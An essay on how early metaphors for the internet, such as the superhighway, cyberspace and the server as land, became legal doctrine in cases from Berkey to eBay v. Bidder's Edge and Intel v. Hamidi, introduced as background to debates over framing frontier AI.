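# Early Metaphors for the Internet in Legal Doctrine, and the Framing of Frontier AI

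## How a comparison becomes a legal rule

In the 1990s, American courts and Congress had to apply existing law to the internet, though almost none of that law mentioned it. They did so largely through comparisons. Lawyers and judges compared the internet to a place that people enter, private property, a publisher, a library and a telephone line, and each comparison brought with it the rules that already governed the familiar thing. Some of those choices governed disputes for decades. A similar argument is now under way about artificial intelligence. Lawyers disagree about whether training a model on books is more like reading them or copying them, and legislators have adopted the word "frontier" for the most capable models.

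Framing means describing a new thing as a kind of familiar thing, so that the rules for the familiar thing seem to apply. It covers metaphor (the internet is a highway) and analogy (running an online forum is like running a bookshop, because neither owner reads everything first). *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of the comparisons people make for AI, uses the two words almost interchangeably because people seem to process both in much the same way. Doctrine is the set of settled rules that courts apply to a type of dispute. Lock-in happens when a rule persists because later decisions rely on it, even though the reasons or the technology behind it have changed.

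### Why judges compare

A judge has to decide a lawsuit even when no statute mentions the technology involved. In the United States, much of the law of contracts, property and torts (civil wrongs) is common law, meaning rules that judges have built up case by case. A judge with a new problem therefore looks for an old case that resembles it.

Suppose a parcel vanishes from an automated locker at a railway station, and the customer sues the company that runs the lockers. A warehouse keeper must take reasonable care of stored goods, while a landlord who rents out a storeroom is normally not liable for thefts from it. The locker resembles both a warehouse and a rented storeroom. The judge must decide which resemblances matter, perhaps who holds the key or who decides what goes in, and that choice largely determines the outcome.

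The Institute for Law & AI collects several reasons from the legal literature for why courts reason by comparison. People reach for known categories when they meet something strange, and stretching an old rule takes less effort than devising a new one. Judges who disagree about the ultimate purpose of property law can also still agree that a locker is like a warehouse. Legal theorists call this an incompletely theorized agreement, and it lets a court decide the case before it without reopening first principles.

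Judges also see comparing new technology with old as part of their job. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, argued in a 1996 speech that the internet needed no special body of law, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig published the best-known reply in 1999. Yet even Lessig, in a 2021 passage in *Unsettled Law* (2024), accepts that the question for a court is at the margin always "how existing doctrine applies to a new set of facts". Unlike legislatures, courts mostly may not start from scratch. *Bridging the Analogy Gap*, a 1997 article on free speech and new media, goes further and blames confusing precedent on courts that failed to compare new technology with old.

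### Precedent

A precedent is an earlier decision that a later court must follow or chooses to follow. One New York case shows how this works, and it also contains a famous warning about metaphor in American law.

In 1916 a motorman's negligence injured Minnie Berkey as she got off a street car in Manhattan. The Third Avenue Railway Company owned nearly all the stock of the company that owned the line, and its "Third Avenue System" marking was on the cars. Berkey sued the parent company. Shareholders are not ordinarily liable for a company's wrongs, so her lawyers argued that the subsidiary was only a screen behind which the parent ran the whole network. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled against her in *Berkey v. Third Ave. Ry. Co* (1926).

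Judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote the opinion, complained that this area of law was "enveloped in the mists of metaphor" (lawyers still speak of "piercing the corporate veil"). He wrote that metaphors in law are "to be narrowly watched" because, "starting as devices to liberate thought, they end often by enslaving it." He asked who paid the motormen, whose bank account took in the fares, and whether the subsidiary had repaid its loans, rather than whether the subsidiary was a screen. He also noted that state law forbade one railway to operate another's franchise without official approval. Finding that the parent secretly ran the line would therefore have meant inferring an illegal contract from some shared directors and a common paint scheme, which the court declined to do.

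Two judges, Frederick Crane and Cuthbert Pound, dissented in *Berkey*. Eight years later, another claimant lost a suit against the same railway in *Anson v. Third Avenue Railways Company* (1934). Pound, by then chief judge, voted for the railway without comment. Crane wrote that he still held the views he had expressed in *Berkey*, but that the case "has become the law" and the new facts were "not dissimilar". Once a few hundred judges have applied a rule this way, even when they think it wrong, the original reasoning hardly matters any more.

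Lower courts must follow the higher courts in their own system, but decisions from other courts are only persuasive. Many of the first internet rulings came from single federal trial judges, whose decisions bind no other court. Other judges often followed them anyway, since a ready-made answer to an unfamiliar question is attractive when no higher court has ruled.

### Who can change the rule

Cardozo was willing to change old rules. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), MacPherson sued Buick after a wheel on his car collapsed. The old common law, with some exceptions, let an injured person sue a careless manufacturer only if he had bought the product directly from it, and MacPherson had bought his car from a dealer. Cardozo's court let him sue, and Cardozo remarked that precedents from the days of the stagecoach did not fit modern travel. So judges can undo rules that judges have made,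 and legislatures can override them by statute, but either can take a long time. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Van Detta, 2026) argues that New York's Appellate Division, the court just below Cardozo's, slowed the change that *MacPherson* had begun. Cardozo wanted an official "ministry of justice", whose purpose Edwin Patterson, writing on Cardozo's theories, describes as correcting anachronisms and filling gaps in judge-made law.

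By contrast, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service and broadcasting, can usually reverse its own rules if it publishes a proposal, takes public comments and gives adequate reasons. A change of president tends to bring commissioners who want to reverse earlier rules. But the agency must stay within the statute Congress gave it, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Once a court has decided what the statute means, the agency has less room to change its position.

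Passing or amending a federal statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Section 230, the 1996 provision that bars courts from treating online services as the publisher of what others post, is one such statute. Courts interpret statutes, and their interpretations also become precedent. The Supreme Court is more reluctant to revise its interpretation of a statute than its own common-law rules, on the theory that Congress can step in if the interpretation is wrong, though in practice Congress may do nothing for thirty years.

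Constitutional rules are the hardest to change. If the Supreme Court holds that the First Amendment protects some kind of speech, Congress cannot reverse the holding by statute. The Court must overrule itself, or two-thirds of both houses must propose an amendment and three-quarters of the states must ratify it. How long a comparison lasts therefore depends on the kind of law it becomes part of. An FCC order that likens internet providers to telephone companies may not survive the next election, whereas a constitutional ruling by the Court that likens a website to a newspaper binds every legislature in the country.

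### What people called the internet

Politicians' favourite metaphor for the internet was the information superhighway. According to Lyman, in *What Should We Call the Net?*, the phrase marked a change of policy, from a research and education network under the first President Bush to the Clinton administration's broader National Information Infrastructure. Magpantay (1994), in *The Information Superhighway Metaphor and the Politics of Public Good*, saw in it an argument that the network, like the interstate highways, must be a public good and that the state should therefore support it. He doubted the premise. Calvert (1998), in *Regulating Cyberspace*, read the metaphor in nearly the opposite way, as a strategically chosen device that favoured a marketplace model of regulation and put the speed and quantity of information above the quality of communication. Both readings are fair, because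 roads are publicly funded and also carry trade, and the phrase does not settle which fact counts.

The phrase "information superhighway" also drew mockery. The Congressional Research Service's *The Information Superhighway* (1994), a briefing for Congress, has a heading that reads "superhighway or superhypeway?" and opens with a prediction by Arthur Ochs Sulzberger, of the *New York Times*, that the superhighway would look more like a road in India, "chaotic, crowded and swarming with cows". But in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal trial judge in New York found the internet analogous to a highway or railroad. That made it an instrument of interstate commerce, over which the states have limited power, and she blocked a state law against indecent material online.

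"Cyberspace" came from William Gibson's science fiction, and it too can be read in more than one way. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, notes that cyberspace might be a new and separate frontier, or just one more territory subject to property rules and state control. The third metaphor, "real" space, treats online activity as an extension of the physical world and subject to ordinary law.

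Other comparisons were with particular businesses, each of which had its own legal duties. A publisher is liable for a defamatory statement as if it had written it. A library or bookshop is liable only if it knew, or should have known, that it was carrying the statement. A telephone company is a common carrier, which must serve all customers on equal terms and does not vet their conversations. The choice of comparison also affected free speech because, as *The Message in the Medium* (1994) explains, the Supreme Court had given each medium its own degree of First Amendment protection, with print the most protected. Some journalists doubted the telephone comparison from the start, and American Journalism Review's *A SLOW Sign on the Information Highway* questioned whether the First Amendment would let the government impose a common carrier's duties on the whole industry.

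Cohen and Blavin (2002), in *Gore, Gibson, and Goldsmith*, describe a succession of metaphors for the internet, from the superhighway to cyberspace to real space. The title names a person for each: Al Gore, the vice president who promoted the superhighway; Gibson, for cyberspace; and Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who argued that existing law could govern online activity. Cohen and Blavin attribute the succession to changes in the network and in how people thought of it. Lawyers keep a metaphor while the likeness seems to outweigh the literal differences, as with the "marketplace of ideas" in free-speech law, and drop it when the likeness no longer seems to. Because the internet kept changing, no metaphor for it stayed convincing for long.

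They also hold that these metaphors "constrained and determined" the development of internet law. But if a change in the network could dislodge a metaphor, then the metaphor partly depended on the facts, and "determined" is too strong. They list the treatment of enslaved African Americans as chattels, or movable property, among the metaphors that lost their value through poor fit. Yet that poor fit had been plain all along, and it took a civil war and a constitutional amendment to remove the rule. This suggests that a bad comparison can last a very long time when enough money and power depend on it.

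### Highlighting and hiding

*Metaphors We Live By* (1980), by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, gives the standard account of how a metaphor misleads without being false. A metaphor highlights some features of a thing and hides others. Their best-known example is describing argument as war. People speak of attacking positions and defending claims, which draws attention to the contest and away from the cooperation that any argument also needs.

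The business comparisons work the same way. Comparing an online service to a telephone line emphasizes that it passes on other people's words, but obscures the things it does that a telephone company does not, such as storing messages, putting them in order and deleting some. The library comparison captures the service's selecting and arranging, but librarians choose their books before shelving them, whereas posts reach a forum before anyone at the company has seen them.

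Comparisons cause more trouble when people forget that they are comparisons. *Figurative Justice* (Bhattacharyya, Guha and Dutta, 2026) gives the example of a company, which a court may treat as a person so that it can sign contracts. If a later court reasons that a company, being a person, must have a right to privacy, the metaphor has become doctrine and people have forgotten its original purpose. By 2003 some scholars thought this had happened to the metaphor of cyberspace as a place, and Lemley, in *Place and Cyberspace*, agreed that it was leading courts to disastrous results.

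### Four questions for lock-in

An opinion can contain an old metaphor and an old rule without one having caused the other. Four questions help to determine whether there was a causal link in any given decision.

1. Did the comparison do work in the reasoning? Judges also use images as decoration. A rough check is to strike the comparison out and see whether the result still follows from what is left. Hricik, in *Reading Too Much Into Nothing*, accepts that metaphors influence judges in internet cases and sees nothing wrong with that. He may be right about many of them, and experiments on metaphor find effects on opinion that are real but modest.

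2. Did later courts rely on the result without arguing it again? Crane's vote in *Anson* is a pure instance. A later court that works through the reasons afresh and arrives at the same place is doing something else, and its agreement counts as some evidence that the rule is a good one.

3. Did the rule outlast the technology it was made for? The stagecoach rule did. Age alone proves little, though, since a rule may survive because it still makes sense, and a yes here means much more when later courts have also stopped giving reasons.

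4. Was another rule available at the time? If every court would have reached the same result under any description, the comparison merely supplied the wording. This is the hardest of the four to answer, because it concerns something that did not happen. A bill that failed in Congress helps, as does a contrary ruling on similar facts. A dissent is probably the best evidence, since it shows a judge with the same record and the same precedents in front of him coming out the other way.

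## The internet as a separate place

Gibson first used the word "cyberspace" in a 1982 short story and made it famous with *Neuromancer* (1984), a novel in which hackers plug themselves into a network and move through stored data as if through a city. Companies in his fiction guard their data behind "ice", short for intrusion countermeasure electronics. Gibson wrote it on a manual typewriter, as Lemley points out. Most people who later used the internet saw only text and pictures on a screen.

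John Perry Barlow gave the word "cyberspace" a political meaning. Barlow, a rancher and a lyricist for the Grateful Dead, co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group for computer users, in 1990. In February 1996, Congress made it a crime to put indecent material online where children could see it, and Barlow replied with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. He described "the global social space we are building" and told governments that it "does not lie within your borders". The manifesto contains very little on how such a space would deal with fraud or libel.

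### A border made of passwords

Johnson and Post, two American lawyers, supplied the legal argument the same year in *Law and Borders*. They first explained why law follows territorial borders. A government has power over the people and things in its territory, and what people do usually affects their neighbours more than strangers far away. People who live inside a border can consent to the laws made there, and the border gives travellers notice that the rules may change. Trademark law depends on all of this. Two unconnected restaurants called Jones', one in Rio de Janeiro and one in Oslo, can each hold rights in the name because diners are unlikely to confuse them.

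Johnson and Post argued that the internet undid all these reasons. Messages cost the same to send over any distance, officials cannot inspect them all at the border, and a determined user can make a connection appear to come from another country. A website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than a website in Belgium does. No local electorate has a better claim than any other to write the rules for a page that everyone can read. Readers also seldom know where the page is stored. Minnesota's attorney general had recently asserted a right to regulate gambling on foreign web pages that Minnesotans could open. Johnson and Post replied that if Minnesota could do that, so could Singapore or Iraq, and every website would fall under every country's law.

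They then proposed a different border, the screens and passwords that people pass through to get online. "No one accidentally strays across the border into Cyberspace", they wrote, so they thought it fair to apply a distinct law to those who cross. Courts could stop asking where in the physical world an online transaction took place and ask instead which rules best suited Cyberspace. A company accused of infringing a foreign trademark could answer that it had used the mark only on the Net. An online libel would count as published only on the Net, and a right of reply there might replace money damages.

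System operators, the people who ran online services, already set conditions for access and could banish anyone who broke them. Users who disliked one service's rules could leave for another's, which is far easier than emigrating. Johnson and Post compared the result to the medieval law merchant, which traders developed for themselves because feudal courts dealt mainly with land. They argued that governments should defer to online rules much as they defer to the internal rules of churches and clubs, except where a government's own "vital interests" were at stake.

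The argument has two weaknesses. Most web pages, including those in the trademark example, opened without a password, so the border was missing in the hard cases. The exception for vital interests could also be broad enough to defeat the rule. Johnson and Post wanted the free flow of information to weigh heavily when Germany tried to block material it had banned, but a German official would have called that ban vital, and Johnson and Post did not say who would settle the disagreement.

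### People in real places

Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, replied that an online transaction involves people in one real place dealing with people in another, just as a telephone call or a letter does. Lawyers had long ago given up the idea that only one place's law can properly govern each event. The Supreme Court had recently applied American antitrust law to reinsurers in London whose conduct was legal in England, because that conduct affected customers in the United States. One country's law often affects people in another, and Goldsmith saw nothing special about this happening online.

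Goldsmith also distinguished default laws, which people can contract out of, from mandatory laws such as criminal law, which they cannot. Online communities can write their own defaults, but someone defamed in a chat room may never have gone online or consented to any of its rules. Johnson and Post had allowed for outsiders' vital interests, yet a system whose legitimacy comes from consent has little to offer people who never consented. On the prospect of every country regulating every website, Goldsmith observed that Tobago could pass a law to bind the whole world but could enforce it only against people it could reach, mostly those with a presence or assets there.

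The two sides drew opposite lessons from one incident. In December 1995 Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute the online service CompuServe over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe blocked the groups for all its customers worldwide because it could not block them in Germany alone. Critics of national regulation often ended the story there, but Goldsmith added that CompuServe went on to offer German users filtering software and began looking for a way to block material only in Germany. He predicted that as such control became cheaper, jurisdiction over online conduct would become "functionally identical" to jurisdiction over offline conduct.

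Easterbrook's 1996 speech likened a separate law of the internet to a "law of the horse". He argued that students would understand disputes over horse sales, kicks and veterinary care better by studying contracts and torts. This objection leaves open whether the general rules give good answers online. Post (2002), in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*, made a related argument against Goldsmith that scale matters, since cross-border disputes may be manageable when they are occasional and unmanageable when nearly everything anyone does online crosses a border.

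American courts never treated cyberspace as a jurisdiction of its own. One part of Johnson and Post's proposal did come about, in the field they used as their running example. Since 1999, private panels have decided many disputes over domain names under a single worldwide policy, which registrants accept by contract. The policy covers a narrow class of cases, and the losing side can still go to a national court.

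### Where a website can be sued

Meanwhile, judges had to answer the question that Johnson and Post called unanswerable. An American court needs power over a defendant, called personal jurisdiction, before it can decide a lawsuit. Since *International Shoe Co. v. Washington* (1945), due process has required a defendant from outside the state to have "minimum contacts" with it. If the lawsuit is about those contacts, the defendant must have deliberately directed its conduct at the state.

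In *Inset Systems v. Instruction Set* (1996), a federal trial judge in Connecticut allowed a trademark suit against a Massachusetts company largely because Connecticut residents could open its website at any hour. By that reasoning, a website is present wherever someone can read it, and anyone who puts up a page can be sued in all fifty states. Johnson and Post had warned of this result. Other judges soon saw the problem. In *Bensusan Restaurant Corp. v. King* (1996), the owner of the Blue Note jazz club in New York sued the owner of a Missouri club with the same name over its website. A New York judge dismissed the case because putting up a page was not the same as aiming it at New York.

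The test that caught on came from *Zippo Manufacturing Co. v. Zippo Dot Com* (1997). The maker of Zippo lighters, a Pennsylvania company, sued a Californian internet news service over its domain names. The federal trial judge in Pennsylvania put websites on a sliding scale:

- A website owner who plainly does business with people in the state, for instance by contracting with them and repeatedly sending them files, is subject to its courts.
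- The owner of a passive site, which only displays information, is not.
- For interactive sites in between, where visitors exchange information with the host computer, the judge considers how interactive and how commercial the exchange is.

The news service had about 3,000 paying subscribers in Pennsylvania and contracts with access providers there, so the judge could easily have reached the same result under the ordinary test without mentioning the rest of the scale.

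A website's interactivity turned out to be a poor guide to whether its operator was targeting a particular state. A passive page can target one person in one state, and the operator of a site with a comment form may not care where its visitors live. In 2002, Lemley reported that courts were returning to the traditional test, applied with some sensitivity to the internet. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had rejected the *Zippo* approach in 2000, and the one covering Maryland and neighbouring states had modified it.

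Yet courts kept citing *Zippo*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, quoted the scale in *Cybersell v. Cybersell* (1997), where it held that a home page open to everyone was not enough for jurisdiction without "something more". In 2003 the appeals court that covers Pennsylvania called *Zippo* a seminal authority, and in 2011 the Ninth Circuit still counted interactivity among the relevant factors. In a 2025 blog post, *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the scale "stupid" and says that for a quarter of a century it in practice let customers in many places sue an online shop wherever it sold. This is a mild form of lock-in. Courts kept the vocabulary after the simple web pages of 1997 were gone, but the traditional test would usually have led to the same result for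 a shop that knowingly shipped goods to a state.

### *Briskin v. Shopify*

The Ninth Circuit returned to the subject in *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc.* (2025). In June 2019 Briskin, a Californian, bought athletic wear on his iPhone from a brand called IABMFG. The payment form appeared to be the shop's own but came from Shopify, a Canadian company that runs online stores for merchants. According to his complaint, Shopify also put tracking cookies on his phone, used them to build a profile of him and sold the data. Briskin sued in California for privacy violations. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and three appeals judges agreed with her in 2023.

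A larger panel of eleven judges reversed that result on April 21, 2025, with one dissent. The court accepted both parties' view that the internet needed no jurisdictional standard of its own. It overruled its earlier cases requiring "differential targeting", meaning proof that the defendant had treated the state differently from others. The court reasoned that this requirement would let a company aim at all fifty states and escape suit in nearly all of them. An interactive platform now "expressly aims" at a state when its contacts there are its own choice rather than random or fortuitous. The majority kept the "something more" requirement from *Cybersell*, so passive display is still not enough.

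Judge Wardlaw, writing for the majority, compared Shopify to someone who enters a Californian's home by deception to copy personal files. The result does not depend on that comparison, because the argument rested on Supreme Court precedents. In 1984 the Court allowed a libel suit in New Hampshire against the magazine *Hustler*, which sold less than one percent of its copies there, and in 2021 it let Montana and Minnesota hear suits against Ford over accidents in those states. The comparison is also set in an ordinary house in California, not in a separate realm.

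Goldsmith had predicted much of this. Shopify conceded that its geolocation technology showed Briskin's phone was in California when it installed the cookies, and the majority relied on that knowledge. But Goldsmith had expected that companies could block a state cheaply. Goldman doubts that Shopify can, because merchants have little use for a payment service that excludes California. Judge Callahan, who dissented, warned that companies would have to block users by location to avoid being sued. Goldman also finds the holding unclear, since it may cover only sellers who know a customer's location, or any site that puts a cookie on a Californian's device. He expected Shopify to appeal to the Supreme Court, which in 2014 had left "questions about virtual contacts for another day".

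Thirty states and the District of Columbia supported Briskin. So did the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which Barlow co-founded and which still hosted his Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace on its website. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024), written with a consumer law centre at Berkeley, argued that a court in California could hear the case.

### From open frontier to private land

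The idea of a separate place thus failed to keep governments out, but judges in lawsuits between private parties used it to give website owners something like the rights of landowners. *Cyberspace as Place, and the Tragedy of the Digital Anticommons* (Hunter, 2003) described this change, and Lemley, in a reply, called it a "curious inversion".

Hunter distinguished whether people think of the internet as a place from whether the law should treat it as one, two questions the earlier debate had conflated. Goldsmith could win the argument about the law without changing how anyone thought. Drawing on cognitive science, Hunter held that people, including judges, understand online life through physical metaphors, mostly without noticing. If a website is a place, it presumably has an owner, who may keep people out. By then, federal judges were treating a company's server as property that outsiders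 could trespass on, as in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), and reading "authorization" in the computer crime statute much like permission to enter a building.

Lemley thinks that Johnson and Post would be appalled by this use of their metaphor. He may be right, but their article already described system operators who set the terms and could banish people, with passwords and entry fees separating one online territory from the next. In their scheme, operators enforced these borders themselves, and users could go elsewhere. In the new cases, courts enforce the operator's wishes, even when the operator has left the site open to the public.

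Hunter feared what economists call an anticommons, in which so many people can exclude others from a resource that it is underused. This is the reverse of the better-known tragedy of the commons, in which nobody can exclude anyone from a shared pasture and the herders overgraze it. A search engine would face Hunter's problem. Lemley notes that it needs access to billions of pages with tens of millions of owners, and no one could buy all those rights. A price-comparison service would have even more trouble, since the shops with the highest prices have the most reason to refuse access.

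Lemley accepted most of this but disputed that the metaphor was a good one, because nobody travels to a website. A user's computer sends a request, and the owner's server, depending on its settings, sends back a page. He added that even a metaphorical place online differs from a physical one. A person can be in many online places at once, and for most purposes a website, unlike a shop, has no limit on how many customers it can hold. A website, unlike land, can also be copied without depriving its owner of it. And online there is no "next door" and no public pavement. If Sotheby's throws a man out of its auction house, he can stand in the street, watch who leaves with a Picasso and ask them about the sale. Someone whom eBay shuts out has no equivalent place to do this. A right to exclude people from a website is therefore stronger than the physical property right it is modelled on.

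Lemley argued that even a judge who accepts the metaphor still has choices, because physical places include roads and parks, and private land comes with limits. Nuisance law, for example, weighs the harm from a neighbour's noise against the value of the activity causing it. Hunter thought the metaphor was too deeply rooted to remove. Lemley was more hopeful, and one of his main examples was personal jurisdiction, where judges had started with analogies to the physical world, seen that these led to lawsuits everywhere, and adjusted.

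It is harder to say how much the metaphor caused. Easterbrook had also urged lawmakers to create property rights online where none existed, so that people could bargain over them. Companies with valuable data had reason to want such rights whatever anyone called the internet. The metaphor probably mattered most because thinking of a website as a place made it easy to apply the rule for land to servers. A landowner can sue a trespasser who does no damage, while the owner of a movable object, such as a server, traditionally has to prove harm. The general gridlock that Hunter feared did not happen. Search engines went on indexing pages without asking each owner, and in June 2003 California's highest court required proof of harm in *Intel v. Hamidi*.

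## The server as property that can be trespassed on

### Why land gets more protection

Someone who walks across a field without permission commits a trespass even if he does no damage. The owner can sue him for a token sum, called nominal damages, and can usually get a court order against repeated visits. But in most American courts, the owner of a chattel, such as a horse or a car, can collect nothing from a stranger who pats the horse or sits in the car without harming it.

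As the Supreme Court of California explained in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the modern tort of trespass to chattels requires an injury. The owner must show that the defendant took the object away, damaged it, or kept him from using it long enough for the loss to be estimated. If the interference is serious enough, the claim becomes conversion, and the defendant must pay the object's full value. The torts scholar William Prosser called trespass to chattels the "little brother of conversion".

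The *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, explains why a landowner can sue over a harmless trespass but the owner of a car cannot sue over harmless meddling. The car's owner may use reasonable force to stop it, for instance by pulling a stranger out of the car, and the Restatement's drafters thought this was protection enough. Land cases suggest another reason. A neighbour who crosses a field for years without objection can acquire a legal right to keep crossing it, so a landowner needs a way to object before any harm is done. Car owners don't face this risk, because repeatedly sitting in someone's parked car creates no right to it.

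A server is a movable machine and therefore a chattel. Blocking a stranger's requests to a server is the equivalent of pulling him out of the owner's car, and much of the later argument depended on how well blocking works.

### Telephone codes and spam

Californian lawyers seldom used trespass to chattels when the state's Court of Appeal revived it in *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996). Teenagers had used a computer to dial a long-distance telephone company's system and try authorization codes in search of free calls. The automated dialling tied up the lines and shut out some paying subscribers. The company sued for conversion. The judges doubted that anyone could convert something as intangible as a code, so they upheld the verdict as trespass to chattels, a claim the company had not pleaded.

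The judges then had to explain what had touched the company's equipment, because trespass traditionally required physical contact. They drew on land disputes in which judges had treated drifting dust and smoke as an entry onto a neighbour's property, and decided that electronic signals were also tangible enough to count. The ordinary chattel rule still supported the verdict because the company had lost the use of its lines, but the judges had now described a signal as something that enters property.

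A federal trial judge in Ohio took up the idea in *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997). Cyber Promotions sent bulk advertising to CompuServe's email customers, ignored demands to stop and got around the filters. CompuServe's witness described a heavy drain on disk space and processing power, a fairly ordinary kind of harm to a machine. The judge also counted the goodwill CompuServe lost when annoyed customers cancelled their accounts, reasoning that the equipment's whole value to the company came from serving those customers.

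The law professor Dan Burk objected that this cut the tort "free from its moorings". An owner who can count lost customers as damage to his server can sue over almost any message that drives customers away. Other federal judges followed *CompuServe* in suits by Hotmail and America Online. The volumes were so large (one spammer allegedly sent more than 92 million messages in seven months) that none of these judges had to decide whether an owner could sue if his servers had handled the messages easily.

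### *eBay v. Bidder's Edge*

The question of whether a server can be trespassed on came up in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Bidder's Edge let shoppers search more than a hundred auction sites at once, and about 69 percent of the items in its database came from eBay. In April 1999 eBay allowed it to copy listings for 90 days while the two negotiated a licence.

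eBay and Bidder's Edge could not agree on how Bidder's Edge would search eBay's site. eBay wanted it to query the site only when a shopper asked for something, while Bidder's Edge wanted to send a program, called a robot or crawler, through the whole site repeatedly to keep its own database current. Bidder's Edge stopped when eBay told it to, then resumed in November after learning that rivals were listing eBay auctions. eBay blocked 169 internet addresses. Bidder's Edge got around the block by routing its requests through other people's computers, and eBay sued.

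Both sides accepted that Bidder's Edge made about 100,000 requests a day, which eBay estimated at between 1.11 and 1.53 percent of the load on its listing servers. eBay put its loss at between $45,323 and $61,804 over ten months, but it calculated this by assigning Bidder's Edge a share of the cost of running the whole system. It identified no extra spending caused by the crawler and could not link the crawler to any breakdown. Its own witness knew of no user who had complained that such crawlers slowed the site. Bidder's Edge had wiped some of its server logs, which may have contained relevant evidence. Judge Ronald Whyte accepted that the missing logs might count against Bidder's Edge but would not presume harm from them.

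eBay argued that the requests were like an army of 100,000 robots sent into a competitor's store every day to check the prices. Whyte wrote that this analogy, "while graphic, appears inappropriate". For it to be accurate, he observed, the robots would have to make up fewer than two in every hundred visitors, stay out of everyone's way and be invisible. Such robots might well threaten no irreparable harm, which eBay had to show was possible to get an order before trial.

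Whyte granted the order anyway, mainly because he thought that if Bidder's Edge could crawl the site, others would do the same, and together they would slow or crash it. One of eBay's experts had asked what would happen if 30 or 40 such companies appeared. At 1.53 percent each, 30 of them would add requests equal to almost half of eBay's existing traffic. Whyte also wrote that even a small use deprived eBay of part of its property, and that the law "recognizes no such right to use another's personal property".

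Such orders were routine in cases about land but had little precedent in cases about chattels. Whyte compared eBay's site to a physical auction house with limited seating, which he wrote could keep out people (or robots) who had no intention of bidding. He concluded that a continuing intrusion on a computer was "more akin to the traditional notion of a trespass to real property". He forbade Bidder's Edge to copy the auction database by robot without written permission, and required eBay to post a $2 million bond in case the order proved wrong.

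### The same facts under different rules

The result depends on how one describes the server, and on whose requests one counts.

| Description | What eBay must prove | Who wins on this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The server is land, and robots walk onto it | Entry without permission | eBay |
| The server is land, and signals reach it | Physical damage | Bidder's Edge |
| The server is a chattel, and only Bidder's Edge's requests count | Measurable harm | Bidder's Edge |
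| The server is a chattel, and likely imitators count too | Probable harm if others follow | eBay |

If the server is land, the 1.53 percent is irrelevant, because eBay had told Bidder's Edge to stay out. But people tend to forget that the land rule helps eBay only if the requests are also treated as physical visitors, a comparison Whyte had called inappropriate. Since 1996, California's highest court has held that electromagnetic fields and other intangible intrusions on land are not trespass unless they cause physical damage.

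Without the land comparison, the judge might still have granted the order, because he also relied on the risk of imitators and on an analogy to patent law, in which judges sometimes grant an order because refusing one would encourage more infringers. The comparison mattered most for the remedy, where chattel precedents gave him little help. His forecast of imitators is open to doubt, since it held Bidder's Edge responsible for what other companies might do. In August 2000, another federal judge in California refused to make that forecast in *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com*, a case about a similar robot. He saw no sign of "dozens or more parasites joining the fray" and held that Ticketmaster had not shown a trespass.

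No higher court reviewed the eBay order, because Bidder's Edge closed its site and settled in 2001. In December of that year, a federal magistrate judge in California ruled on a company that had copied hidden code from a competitor's web pages. The judge cited *eBay* as support for the rule that merely using someone's computer is a trespass, even without harm. Whyte had not held that, although his sentence about small uses is easy to read that way. The magistrate judge's rule was close to the one for land, but the order it relied on, issued 19 months earlier, was tentative and based on a forecast.

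### *Intel v. Hamidi*

California's highest court stopped this in 2003. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, ran a group that criticized the company's treatment of its employees. Over 21 months he sent six emails to as many as 35,000 Intel addresses, using a directory he had received anonymously. He removed anyone who asked from his list. When Intel tried to block the messages, he sent them from other computers, and he sent another round after the company demanded in writing that he stop. The emails did not slow or damage Intel's system, but employees discussed them and technical staff spent time trying to block them.

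Intel dropped its claim for damages and asked only for an order against further emails. The trial judge granted it, and the Court of Appeal affirmed by two votes to one. The Supreme Court of California reversed by four to three, with an appeal court judge filling in as one of the four. Across the three courts, six of the eleven judges sided with Intel, so the Supreme Court could clearly have adopted a different rule.

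Justice Kathryn Werdegar, writing for the majority, held that Intel was complaining about what the emails said. She compared them to an unpleasant letter, which may distress its reader but does not injure the mailbox. She rejected lost working time as harm to the computers because employees are not chattels, and she rejected the hours spent blocking the emails because a plaintiff cannot create an injury by taking steps to prevent one. She left the spam cases standing because they involved real strain on equipment. She interpreted *eBay* as a case about threatened harm and wrote that its sentence about small uses, taken alone, would misstate the law.

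Intel's supporters also asked the court to change the law. The law professor Richard Epstein, writing for several industry groups, proposed that judges apply the rules for trespass to land to every server and interactive website. In Werdegar's paraphrase, a company's server would be its castle. She traced part of the argument to the habit of speaking of the internet as a space, and replied that "Metaphor is a two-edged sword." She pointed out that people also call the internet the Net, which suggests a fisherman's chattel, and the Web, which suggests neither land nor chattels.

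Justice Werdegar's better argument was that the metaphor of the server as land would not have helped Intel even if the court had accepted it, because in California signals that do no physical damage are not trespass to land. Intel would have had to treat the emails as tiny messengers running through its hallways. Epstein had pointed out that a server, unlike most movable objects, must stay at a known address to be useful. Werdegar replied that the same is true of a telephone, and nobody treats an unwelcome call as a trespass to land.

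Justice Janice Rogers Brown, in dissent, imagined a political candidate who sprays a slogan in washable paint on his rival's cars. The cars are undamaged, but she thought the rival surely deserved a court order to stop it. She argued that the harm requirement limits the money an owner can recover, not his right to prevent an intrusion. In a 1904 case, a man with permission to cross his neighbour's land kept leaving the gates open, and the court ordered him to stop without proof of damage. Brown saw no reason to treat movable property differently. She also objected that, since everyone agreed Intel could lawfully block Hamidi's emails if it was able to, the majority had left Intel with a right to exclude him but no remedy when he got around the block.

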